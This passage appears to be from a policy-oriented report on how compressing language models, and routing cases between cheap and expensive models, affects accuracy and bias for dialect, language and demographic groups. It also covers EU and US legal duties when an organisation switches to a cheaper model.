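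Between 90% and 94% of the experts chosen to be kept were the same whether the samples were English or Lithuanian, so a small number of deletions probably caused most of the damage. In the last layers, the router sent 55–72% of its Lithuanian selections to eight experts, compared with 19–39% of its English ones. Calibrating on Lithuanian text prevented most of the loss without significantly reducing English reading accuracy. But when the researchers removed half the experts, even the models calibrated on Lithuanian lost 6 to 15 points in that language. Lithuanian is an official language of the European Union, so this problem is not limited to languages that few organisations encounter.

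Pruning individual weights can have a similar effect. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of Qwen3 8B's weights using the pruning method Wanda. The model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili when it had to write its own answers. Multiple-choice tests hid much of this damage. The pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but could no longer write it for 39% of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, compared with 12% in English.

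This suggests a system that only chooses between fixed options may lose less than one that writes text. But fixed options don't guarantee safety, because the Lithuanian reading test was also multiple-choice.

A smaller model can be a better choice than a heavily pruned larger one. Choenni and Titov (2025) found in *M-Wanda* that Llama models with half their weights removed did not outperform the next smaller intact Llama model.

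### Dialect in content moderation

Large platforms must check huge numbers of posts, so they have a strong reason to use small, cheap classifiers. Amazon's moderation service, for example, uses models based on BERT and costs a hundredth of a cent per 100 characters. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to this and four other commercial services. The services too often flagged posts that argued against hate speech, reclaimed a slur, or were about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hateful posts that used coded language.

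These errors can affect dialect speakers because classifiers rely heavily on individual words, and a word that is an insult in one community can be friendly in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than features of white-aligned English did. If the people who label training data misread harmless posts in a dialect, the classifier learns to repeat their mistakes.

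It is less clear that shrinking a classifier makes this worse. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, DistilBERT was less consistent than BERT across African American and standard English, but it was no more negative towards African American English.

Developers often train large chat models with reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream English. The reward models also often scored the dialect texts lower, so training with these models could teach a chat model of any size to favour mainstream English.

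### Prejudice that dialect reveals

A model can understand a text correctly and still judge its writer by the dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how models judged the writers of texts in African American English and standard American English. The texts did not mention race. Models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Larger models expressed less open prejudice when a prompt named a racial group, but they were no less prejudiced when only the dialect indicated race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

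The finding weakens the case for paying for a larger model to avoid prejudice. It also means a counterfactual test that changes only names or racial labels can miss the problem. A tester would need to rewrite the text in another dialect while keeping its meaning the same.

Newer studies have found similar prejudice, but they do not settle whether model size affects it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) had models associate traits with the writers of tweets that had the same meaning in both dialects. The bias was stronger when models saw the two tweets together, which matters for hiring systems that compare applicants in pairs. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas naming the race reduced it in the study by Hofmann and colleagues. This may be because developers train models to avoid negative statements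 about racial groups but pay less attention to dialects.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the research to housing decisions and two Nigerian varieties of English. They found prejudice linked to both the race and the prestige associated with a variety. This prejudice appeared in the probabilities that models assigned to words, so a test of only the final text could miss it, even though a decision model bases its answers directly on such probabilities.

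Many applicants write English as a second language and could face the same problems, but few studies of dialect and compression have included them.

### When a small model serves people better

A small model trained for one language can outperform larger general ones. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a test of Lithuanian noun cases in which a model trained only on Lithuanian beat multilingual models. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a family of models with tokenizers designed for Bangla. The models' developers argue that performance depends largely on the tokenizer and the quality of the training text. In *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), small single-language models learned better when distilled from a teacher model adapted to that language than from a general multilingual one.

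These results support building specialised models, but they come from tests of language ability, so they do not show that such a model would assess job applications or symptoms more fairly.

Cost is the other argument for small models. Somide estimates that a health service answering 200,000 messages a month with GPT-5 would pay about $51,000 a year in English and $377,000 in Amharic. A clinic that cannot afford the Amharic price may offer no service in that language. Providers also charge in dollars, so the price rises when the local currency falls. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the Nigerian naira's decline increased the cost of the same service by about half.

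Somide's figures show that high prices could exclude people, but they don't measure how often this happens. A cheap model must also work well enough to be useful. In Soualhi's tests, the two small Gemma 4 models scored 36% and 49% in Swahili before quantization, but only 13% and 23% in Yoruba, where guessing would give 10%. Both models might be useful for some tasks in Swahili, but the smaller one would be little better than guessing in Yoruba.

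The argument that smaller models widen access is strongest when the alternative is no service and users can check the answers. A farmer, for example, can check crop advice with a neighbour. The argument is weaker in triage if a nurse would otherwise have read the patient's message, because a model that misinterprets the message could delay care. It does not justify switching to a smaller model when an organisation already serves these people with a better one, since they would have access either way.

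## Can the savings be kept without the harm?

An organisation can limit the harm from a cheaper model by choosing a less aggressive or fairer compression method, or by using the cheaper model for only some cases and sending the rest to the original model or a person. Both approaches have helped in experiments. However, researchers have tested fairness-aware compression mainly on stereotype questions and photographs, and a system that sends on only uncertain cases will miss errors affecting a minority group if the small model makes them confidently.

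### Rounding with a fairness term

GPTQ, the quantization method that adjusts the remaining weights after each rounding error, tries only to reproduce the original model's output. *Fair-GPTQ* adds a term for bias. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "She is good at math" and "He is good at math", and looks for the rounded weights W′ that minimise:

‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′X₀ − W′X₁‖²

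Here W stands for a layer's original weights, and X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for the two sentences. The first two terms keep the output for each sentence close to the original. The third measures the gap between the two outputs, and α sets how much that gap counts.

Suppose the original output is 0.4 for one sentence and 0.8 for the other. When α is 0.1, the best compromise is about 0.43 and 0.77, which shrinks the gap by a sixth. When α is 0.5, it is 0.5 and 0.7, which halves the gap. The method is therefore meant to make the model less biased than the original, but it moves outputs away from the original ones, which can reduce accuracy.

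The researchers used 4,212 sentence pairs from StereoSet and set α to 0.1. The table shows how often 4-bit models correctly answered "unknown" on UnQover, a set of ambiguous questions similar to those in BBQ. Guessing would score 33%.

| | Original | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base version | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
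| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% |

The new models ran as fast as ordinary GPTQ models and needed no more memory. The effect on ability varied by model. The Mistral chat model's accuracy on science questions fell from 78.5% with GPTQ to 75.1%, while Llama's rose slightly. OPT-6.7B, an older model, became noticeably worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 10.8 to 13.2.

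Bias also rose in some categories. On BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, OPT's bias score fell for nationality, gender and religion but rose for disability and race. In another experiment, the researchers applied the fairness term only to the lowest tenth of the Mistral chat model's layers. The share of correct "unknown" answers rose slightly on questions about religion but fell from 35.1% to 20.7% on questions about race and from 25.4% to 13.8% on questions about nationality.

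Raising α to 0.25 increased the Mistral chat model's UnQover score to 75.5%, but raising it further to 0.5 cut the score to 39.5%. *Fair-GPTQ* therefore advises users to choose α by testing on their own task.

All of this evidence comes from stereotype benchmarks. "Unknown" is always the right answer on UnQover, so a model that overused it would also score well, and some models did overuse it in Paxton and colleagues' tests. These results don't show whether the method would make a shortlist or a triage rating fairer.

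### Pruning with a fairness term

*Debias-SparseGPT*, which shares three researchers with *Fair-GPTQ*, applies a similar idea to pruning. If E is the change that pruning makes to a layer's weights, the method minimises:

½(‖EX₀‖² + ‖EX₁‖²) + ‖E(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The last term measures how much pruning changes the gap between the two outputs, whereas the quantization method penalises the gap itself. The total is 1 if pruning raises both outputs by 1, but 5 if it raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Minimising the total therefore favours errors that affect both sentences alike. This should stop pruning from adding bias, but it does not target bias the model already had.

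The largest gain came from Llama 3.1 8B with one weight in every four removed. It answered "unknown" to 60.5% of UnQover questions, compared with 35.6% after ordinary SparseGPT pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B improved only from 70.6% to 74.4%. The paper suggests that Llama changed more because its answers were much less certain to begin with.

The method worked less well where pruning saves the most. With two weights in every four removed, Qwen generated 73 tokens per second on an Nvidia chip instead of 28, but the method's UnQover score was 24.9%, worse than ordinary SparseGPT's 28.5%. Adding 256 varied chat dialogues to the sample text raised the method's score to 47.3%. The same dialogues raised ordinary SparseGPT's score to 42.5%, so most of the gain came from better sample text and only about 5 points from the fairness term.

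Even the improved version scored far below the unpruned model's 73.2% on UnQover. It also did worse on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, scoring 54.2%, down from 68.7% before pruning. The bias tests again covered only stereotypes and were in English.

### A limit on each group's loss

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, take a more direct approach. They limit how much more accuracy any group may lose than the average. If A is overall accuracy and A_g is accuracy on group g, every group must satisfy:

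[A_g(original) − A_g(pruned)] − [A(original) − A(pruned)] ≤ ε

Here ε is the tolerance. In the earlier example of 10,000 job applicants, group B lost 8 points of accuracy and the overall loss was 0.8 points. The left side is therefore 7.2 points for group B, so a tolerance of 2 points would rule out the replacement.

To meet the limit, the method retrains the pruned model and gives each group a penalty weight, which starts at zero:

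new weight = max(0, old weight + step × (left side − ε))

The weight grows as long as the group exceeds the limit, and a larger weight makes training focus more on that group. A small group may have only a few examples in each batch of training data, so the method estimates the group's accuracy from its most recent examples across several batches.

The method worked well on the training data but poorly on new data. In one experiment, the researchers removed 90% of the weights from a classifier of face photographs and defined groups by race and gender. On the training images, the largest left-side value was 10.0 points with ordinary retraining and 1.0 with the method. On new images, it fell only from 3.1 to 2.3, a difference small enough to be chance. In a test with 100 object categories, the value on new images was 14.3 points without the method and 13.8 with it.

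Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried, including their own, solved the problem on unseen data. That is a serious limitation, because hiring and triage models are used on people who were not in the training data. They also tested the methods only on images.

The formula is still useful as a condition for accepting a replacement model, however the developer produced that model. It needs a separate limit on the overall loss, because a model that lost 10 points on every group would satisfy the formula.

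### Simpler choices

An organisation can store each weight in 8 bits instead of 4, which still halves the memory the original model's weights need. Significant changes in bias were much rarer at 8 bits in tests by Hua and colleagues, which included predictions of income and loan default and stereotype questions. But 8 bits is not always safe, as Gee and colleagues found with a toxicity classifier. Including the rounding in training can help.

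Developers can also choose more representative calibration text. This choice seems to matter little at 4 bits. *Fair-GPTQ* reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, quantized with ordinary GPTQ, scored between 71.3% and 72.0% on UnQover whether the calibration text came from the web or from either of two stereotype datasets. The choice matters more in heavy pruning, as the added chat dialogues and the Lithuanian experiments both showed. These studies tested stereotypes and language ability, and did not compare errors on real applications from different groups. Still, adding the dialects and languages that applicants use takes very little work.

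A third option is to set a new decision threshold after the switch. If the original model's pass mark was 60 and the replacement scores every applicant 3 points lower, moving the mark to 57 restores the original decisions. If the replacement scores only group B lower, moving the mark for everyone would also admit more members of group A, and setting a separate mark for each group raises legal questions. The replacement may also be worse at distinguishing qualified members of group B from unqualified ones. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a lower mark would reject fewer qualified people but accept more unqualified ones.

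Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tried a separate threshold for each group on real online comments, using the small model DistilBERT. The error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments that mentioned white people than for comments that mentioned no group, and a separate threshold reduced this gap only to 19.7 points. For comments that mentioned Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Surana attributes the failure to harmless comments with very high toxicity scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. This experiment is closer to a real decision than a stereotype test is, but it groups comments by the people they mention, who may not be the people who wrote them.

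### How a cascade works

A cascade keeps the original model for difficult cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, introduced the approach for large language models. Their system works as follows:

1. The cheapest model answers the question.
2. A small scoring model estimates how reliable the answer is, from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, the system asks the next model, and it accepts whatever the last model answers.

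One of their cascades read news headlines and predicted the direction of the gold price. It accepted an answer from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, if the answer's score was above 0.96. If not, it sent the headline to a second cheap model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if its score was above 0.37. It sent the remaining headlines to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong.

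Chen and colleagues reported savings of up to 98% on tasks involving news, court documents and reading comprehension. They did not report errors by group. Their method chooses the models and thresholds that give the highest average accuracy within a budget, so it could allow more errors on a small group to reduce errors on a large one.

A simpler kind of cascade uses the small model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives its chosen answer. The saving depends on how many cases it passes on:

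cost per case = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

In the CV-screening study, 1,000 screenings cost $0.14 with Jev and $9.50 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Screening all 1,000 CVs with Jev and passing 20% of them on to Sol would therefore cost $2.04, or 79% less than using Sol for all of them. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that the saving shrinks when the small model is unreliable, because each case it passes on requires a full call to the large one.

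Human review costs much more than running a model. If a recruiter earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each CV, reviewing 200 of the 1,000 CVs costs $300, more than 30 times the price of running Sol on all 1,000. Human review may be worth that, but an organisation that adds it to make a cheap model safe will not save any money.

### When the small model is confidently wrong

A cascade corrects a group's errors only if the small model is less confident when it is wrong about that group. The number to check is the error rate among accepted cases. If c(x) is the model's confidence and τ is the threshold, it is:

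error rate among accepted cases = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a, c(x) ≥ τ)

The table shows two possibilities for group B, using the same 10,000 applicants, the replacement as the small model, and one threshold for everyone. The small model makes 200 errors on B in both cases, but most are made with high confidence in one case and low confidence in the other.

| | Group A | Group B, confident errors | Group B, uncertain errors |
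|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small model's errors | 720 (8%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Cases passed on | 1,800 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
| Errors among those passed on | 540 | 40 | 160 |
| Cases accepted | 7,200 | 800 | 500 |
| Errors among those accepted | 180 (2.5%) | 160 (20%) | 40 (8%) |

If B's errors are confident, the error rate among accepted cases is 4.25% overall, less than half of the small model's 9.2% on all cases. The employer would probably be pleased, but B has gained nothing. Even if the original model made no mistakes on the cases it received, 160 members of B would still get a wrong decision, compared with 120 under the original model alone.

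Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in real data. They tested models on five datasets, two of them text, and accepted only predictions above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were worse:

- In photographs of celebrities, accuracy on this group fell as the threshold rose.
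- In toxicity detection, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- In MultiNLI, the sentence-logic test, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about. Accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The explanation depends on the margin, Jones and colleagues' term for the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, they measure confidence as ½ log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen answer. This is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is about 88%. A threshold removes the cases with margins close to zero and keeps the rest, including the confident errors. The table shows what happens if each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

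| Group's average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy at 88% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

The same threshold cuts the error rate by about three-quarters for the first group and a fifth for the second, but raises it for the third. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of symmetric curves, a higher threshold helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and hurts one whose accuracy starts below 50%.

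Confident errors often come from misleading cues. In one of the datasets, the model checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. A cascade that relied on the model's confidence could leave them undiagnosed.

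Surana's toxicity classifier shows the same pattern with online comments. When it decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate on comments that mentioned white people fell by only about half and was still 11 percentage points higher than on comments that mentioned no group. For comments that mentioned women, the gap almost disappeared. The confidence rule that Havinga tested on decision models had a similar weakness on stereotype questions.

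Fairer training might solve the problem, but the evidence conflicts. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group DRO, which reduces the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst group then rose with the confidence threshold on all five datasets. Surana used the same kind of training on comments from the same source, but the error rate rose as the classifier passed on more cases, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. The two studies used different models and defined the groups differently. Both required a group label for each training example, which an employer may not have.

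A cascade may also behave differently on unfamiliar text. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that earlier research tested cascades mainly on clean data similar to the training data. A message in dialect or with many spelling mistakes may differ from such data.

### When a minority's cases are passed on

If the small model is uncertain about group B, the cascade can help B. In the last column of the applicant table, the cascade sends half of B's applications to the original model, compared with a fifth of A's. If the original model makes 80 errors on those 500 B applications, B has 120 errors in total, the same as before the switch. The employer still saves money on the other half of B's applications and on most of A's.

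*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups, but it is not always. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer maths questions, and had them withhold about 20% of their predictions. The share withheld was 19–22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. It varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

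A stricter threshold for a group with many errors can force a cascade to pass on more of that group's cases. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the error rate and gave each group the loosest threshold that met it with a safety margin. They tested three small language models on exam questions, grouped by topic and difficulty. On the easier of two exams, models with a single threshold exceeded the limit in about 11% of trials, and in up to 47% when the mix of questions changed. With separate thresholds, two of the models never exceeded it.

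As a result, the share of questions these two models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. At the prices above, passing another 30% of CVs to Sol would add $2.85 per thousand. Small groups are also hard to assess, because showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10% requires at least 29 accepted cases with no errors. On the harder exam, separate thresholds either stopped the models from answering at all or failed to keep every group within the limit. Salem and colleagues did not test demographic groups or decisions about people.

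When the second stage is a human reviewer, having a case passed on can be a disadvantage. In the example, half of group B would wait for a reviewer, compared with a fifth of group A. A day's delay may not matter much to a job applicant, but an hour's delay could harm an emergency patient, and a moderated post may lose most of its audience before it is reviewed.

The mix of cases can also affect the reviewer's judgement. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that systems of this kind can send reviewers a disproportionate number of cases from the rarer categories. Their experiment with 226 people showed that a lopsided mix can lead reviewers to make worse decisions. The categories were possible answers, such as "urgent" or "not urgent" in triage, so the study does not show how reviewers respond to a queue filled mainly with one demographic group.

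A cascade can be unfair even when both of its stages are fair. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves this with a constructed example. In a simpler example, a model and a recruiter each accept 70% of qualified applicants in both group A and group B. In group A they miss different people, so a system that sends each applicant to whichever of the two would judge them correctly could accept nearly everyone who is qualified. In group B they miss the same people, so the system can accept at most 70% of those who are qualified.

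### Routers that choose a model in advance

A router chooses a model based only on the text, before any model has answered. This avoids paying for two calls, but the router needs a quick way to judge difficulty. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, tested a common one, text length, with three levels of model.

Koul compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with corrected versions. The router usually chose the same model for both, but it sent the learner's version to a weaker model in 1,272 cases and to a stronger one in 474. Its choice changed for a larger share of 279 trivia questions that software had converted into other varieties of English. The Indian English version went to a weaker model than the original 101 times and to a stronger one 34 times. For African American English, the counts were 68 and 42. The converted questions often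 leave out small words, as when "when did X air" becomes "when X air", so the router treats them as easier.

Accuracy did not measurably fall on the questions that the router moved to weaker models. Koul suggests this is because the questions were all short and similar in length. The models themselves caused a larger gap between varieties of English than the routing did. Claude Opus, the strongest of the three, answered 60.2% of the questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. Sending everyone to Opus would therefore still not treat them equally, but it would give speakers of all three varieties far more correct answers than the 8B model, which scored between 26% and 32%.

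Measures of grammatical complexity and reading difficulty did not show the same bias, and some favoured the learners' sentences. An organisation could therefore avoid this problem by not routing on length. Koul also describes a 2026 router that limits how much service quality can vary across regions and languages. An organisation could also send every message in a language the small model handles badly to the large model, but it would then lose the saving in that language.

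A router can also choose models according to how they handle particular kinds of bias. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) trained routers to recognise which social category a question concerned, such as age or disability, so they could pick a suitable model. On benchmark questions about bias, a router with 1 billion parameters recognised questions about gender 43% of the time, compared with 92% for one with 32 billion. These results suggest that a sufficiently accurate router may cost more to run than the small model it is meant to supervise.

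## What does the law require when the model changes?

Few laws expressly require an organisation to test a cheaper model before using it to make decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its main rules for hiring and triage systems do not apply until December 2027. Most US laws prohibit discriminatory results without prescribing how employers should avoid them. An employer that switches models without testing often breaks no rule, but it may be liable if the new model discriminates.

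### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality, documentation and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also includes emergency patient triage, decisions about public benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not include ordinary content moderation or claims on car and home insurance, so a company that changes the model behind those tasks does not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

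The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard for how large a change in bias matters.

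The Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when its rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly later. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A vendor that replaces the model in its CV-screening product in November 2027 might avoid the Act's requirements, while one that replaces it in January 2028 might have to meet all of them. This gives vendors a reason to switch early, perhaps before they have tested the replacement properly. It could also discourage them from replacing an old model with a fairer one later.

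### When a replacement needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, its vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the vendor does this itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers a change made after release that meets both of these conditions:

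1. The change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the vendor assessed it.

Switching a CV screener to a cheaper model doesn't change its purpose, so whether the switch is a substantial modification depends on whether it affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate or more biased. A vendor can hardly know this without testing, so it needs test results to support a claim that the switch is not a substantial modification, even though the Act does not state a separate duty to test every replacement.

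*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, points towards a broad reading. It gives a change of software architecture as an example of what can require a new assessment. However, recitals guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding by themselves.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a retailer whose vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring system with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Schnurr concludes that what the law requires depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. The paper, from a research series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, calls for official guidance and suggests criteria for it, including whether a change significantly affects bias. It also names distillation among the technical changes that can alter a system's risks.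 It does not mention quantization or pruning, but both change a model's weights and can change its decisions, so the same reasoning should apply.

The exception for planned changes gives vendors some control over whether a new model needs a fresh assessment. A vendor could state in its first assessment that it may replace the model whenever the new one passes a specified set of tests. If those tests limit each group's excess loss, the plan could protect applicants better than a fresh assessment with vague criteria. But if the plan allows any model with similar average accuracy, it could allow harm to particular groups that the average hides. Schnurr notes that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment.

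The definition also fits poorly when several systems work together. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor updates its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate, the second system's alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed that system. A hospital that replaces its triage model could have the same problem with any system that uses the triage rating.

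Testing for bias may require data on ethnicity or health, which EU law treats as sensitive. The 2026 regulation allows vendors and the organisations that use their systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Under these conditions, an employer can lawfully compare two models' error rates across ethnic groups, but this provision does not require it to.

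EU discrimination law already applies when an employer changes models. It prohibits neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about job-sharing, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely on the ground that avoiding it would cost more. This ruling is a serious obstacle for an employer whose only reason for using a more discriminatory model is its lower price.

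### City and state laws in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the most specific test for bias. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum result. The law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, so an employer that gives a model's score little weight may not be covered.

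The law does not specify whether a tool with a new model is still the same tool. The case for treating it as a new tool seems stronger, because the employer must publish the date it began using the specific tool that the auditor examined. An audit of the original model's past decisions also contains no information about the replacement. An employer could still argue that last March's audit remains valid until next March. Even a new audit would miss some problems, because the required figures are selection rates, which do not show how many qualified people the tool rejected.

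California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, prohibit employers from using systems that discriminate. They don't require employers to test for bias, but when someone brings a claim, a court can consider whether the employer did so, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A test of the original model would be weak evidence for an employer that has since replaced it. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years, which could help a claimant compare the two models.

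California's privacy regulations have a trigger closer to the EU's. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. They must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, such as one that makes a harm more likely. Replacing a model could qualify if it increased the risk of discrimination. But the business has to recognise the increase, and it can make the change before it updates the assessment.

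Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these purposes. The statute does not require a bias test, either when an employer starts using a model or after it changes models.

The clearest duty was in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required organisations to assess a high-risk system every year, and again within 90 days of a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. But the state replaced the Act weeks before it was due to take effect, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that it never will. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law, SB 26-189, removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Holland & Knight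 (2026) reports that it also removes the yearly impact assessments.

The new law instead requires documentation and gives people certain rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The documentation must cover a system's training data and limitations. Switching models will probably require new documentation, even if it requires no new test, because a new model usually has different training data or limitations.

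### Health care

A federal rule issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers tools that support decisions about patient care. Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A triage model that reads a patient's age and sex in the notes would plausibly count as using such factors.

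The rule describes this duty as ongoing, so a hospital cannot rely indefinitely on what it learned about the original model. However, the rule does not specify a test or a deadline after the model changes. A hospital could comply by asking the vendor for evidence and keeping a person in charge of the final rating, without itself measuring error rates by group.

### How a disparate impact claim works

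Disparate impact is the US doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. A claim has three steps:

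1. The claimant shows that a specific practice, such as screening CVs with a particular model, causes a disparity between groups defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would have met the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

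The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to avoid using the doctrine as a basis for liability as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, then told its staff to close pending cases based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

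An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue employers under Title VII, and states can still enforce their own laws. The order mainly affects who brings cases. Applicants rarely know which model an employer used to reject them, let alone the results for other applicants, so an employer that switches to a more biased model is now less likely to be caught.

### The four-fifths rule

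Federal agencies adopted a check for the first step in 1978. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of a disparity. The table applies this check to the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, in which 300 members of group B are qualified and the replacement model makes 80 more errors on B. The extra errors are split evenly between wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances in one version, and are all wrongful rejections in the other.

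| | Original model | Replacement, errors split | Replacement, all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 3,150 (35%) | 3,150 (35%) | 3,150 (35%) |
| Selected from B | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) | 220 (22%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Errors on B | 120 (12%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified members of B rejected | 60 (20%) | 100 (33%) | 140 (47%) |

With split errors, the replacement model rejects 40 more qualified members of group B, but the impact ratio does not change, so a New York audit would report the same ratio for both models. The problem shows up under the rule only when the errors reduce the number of people selected.

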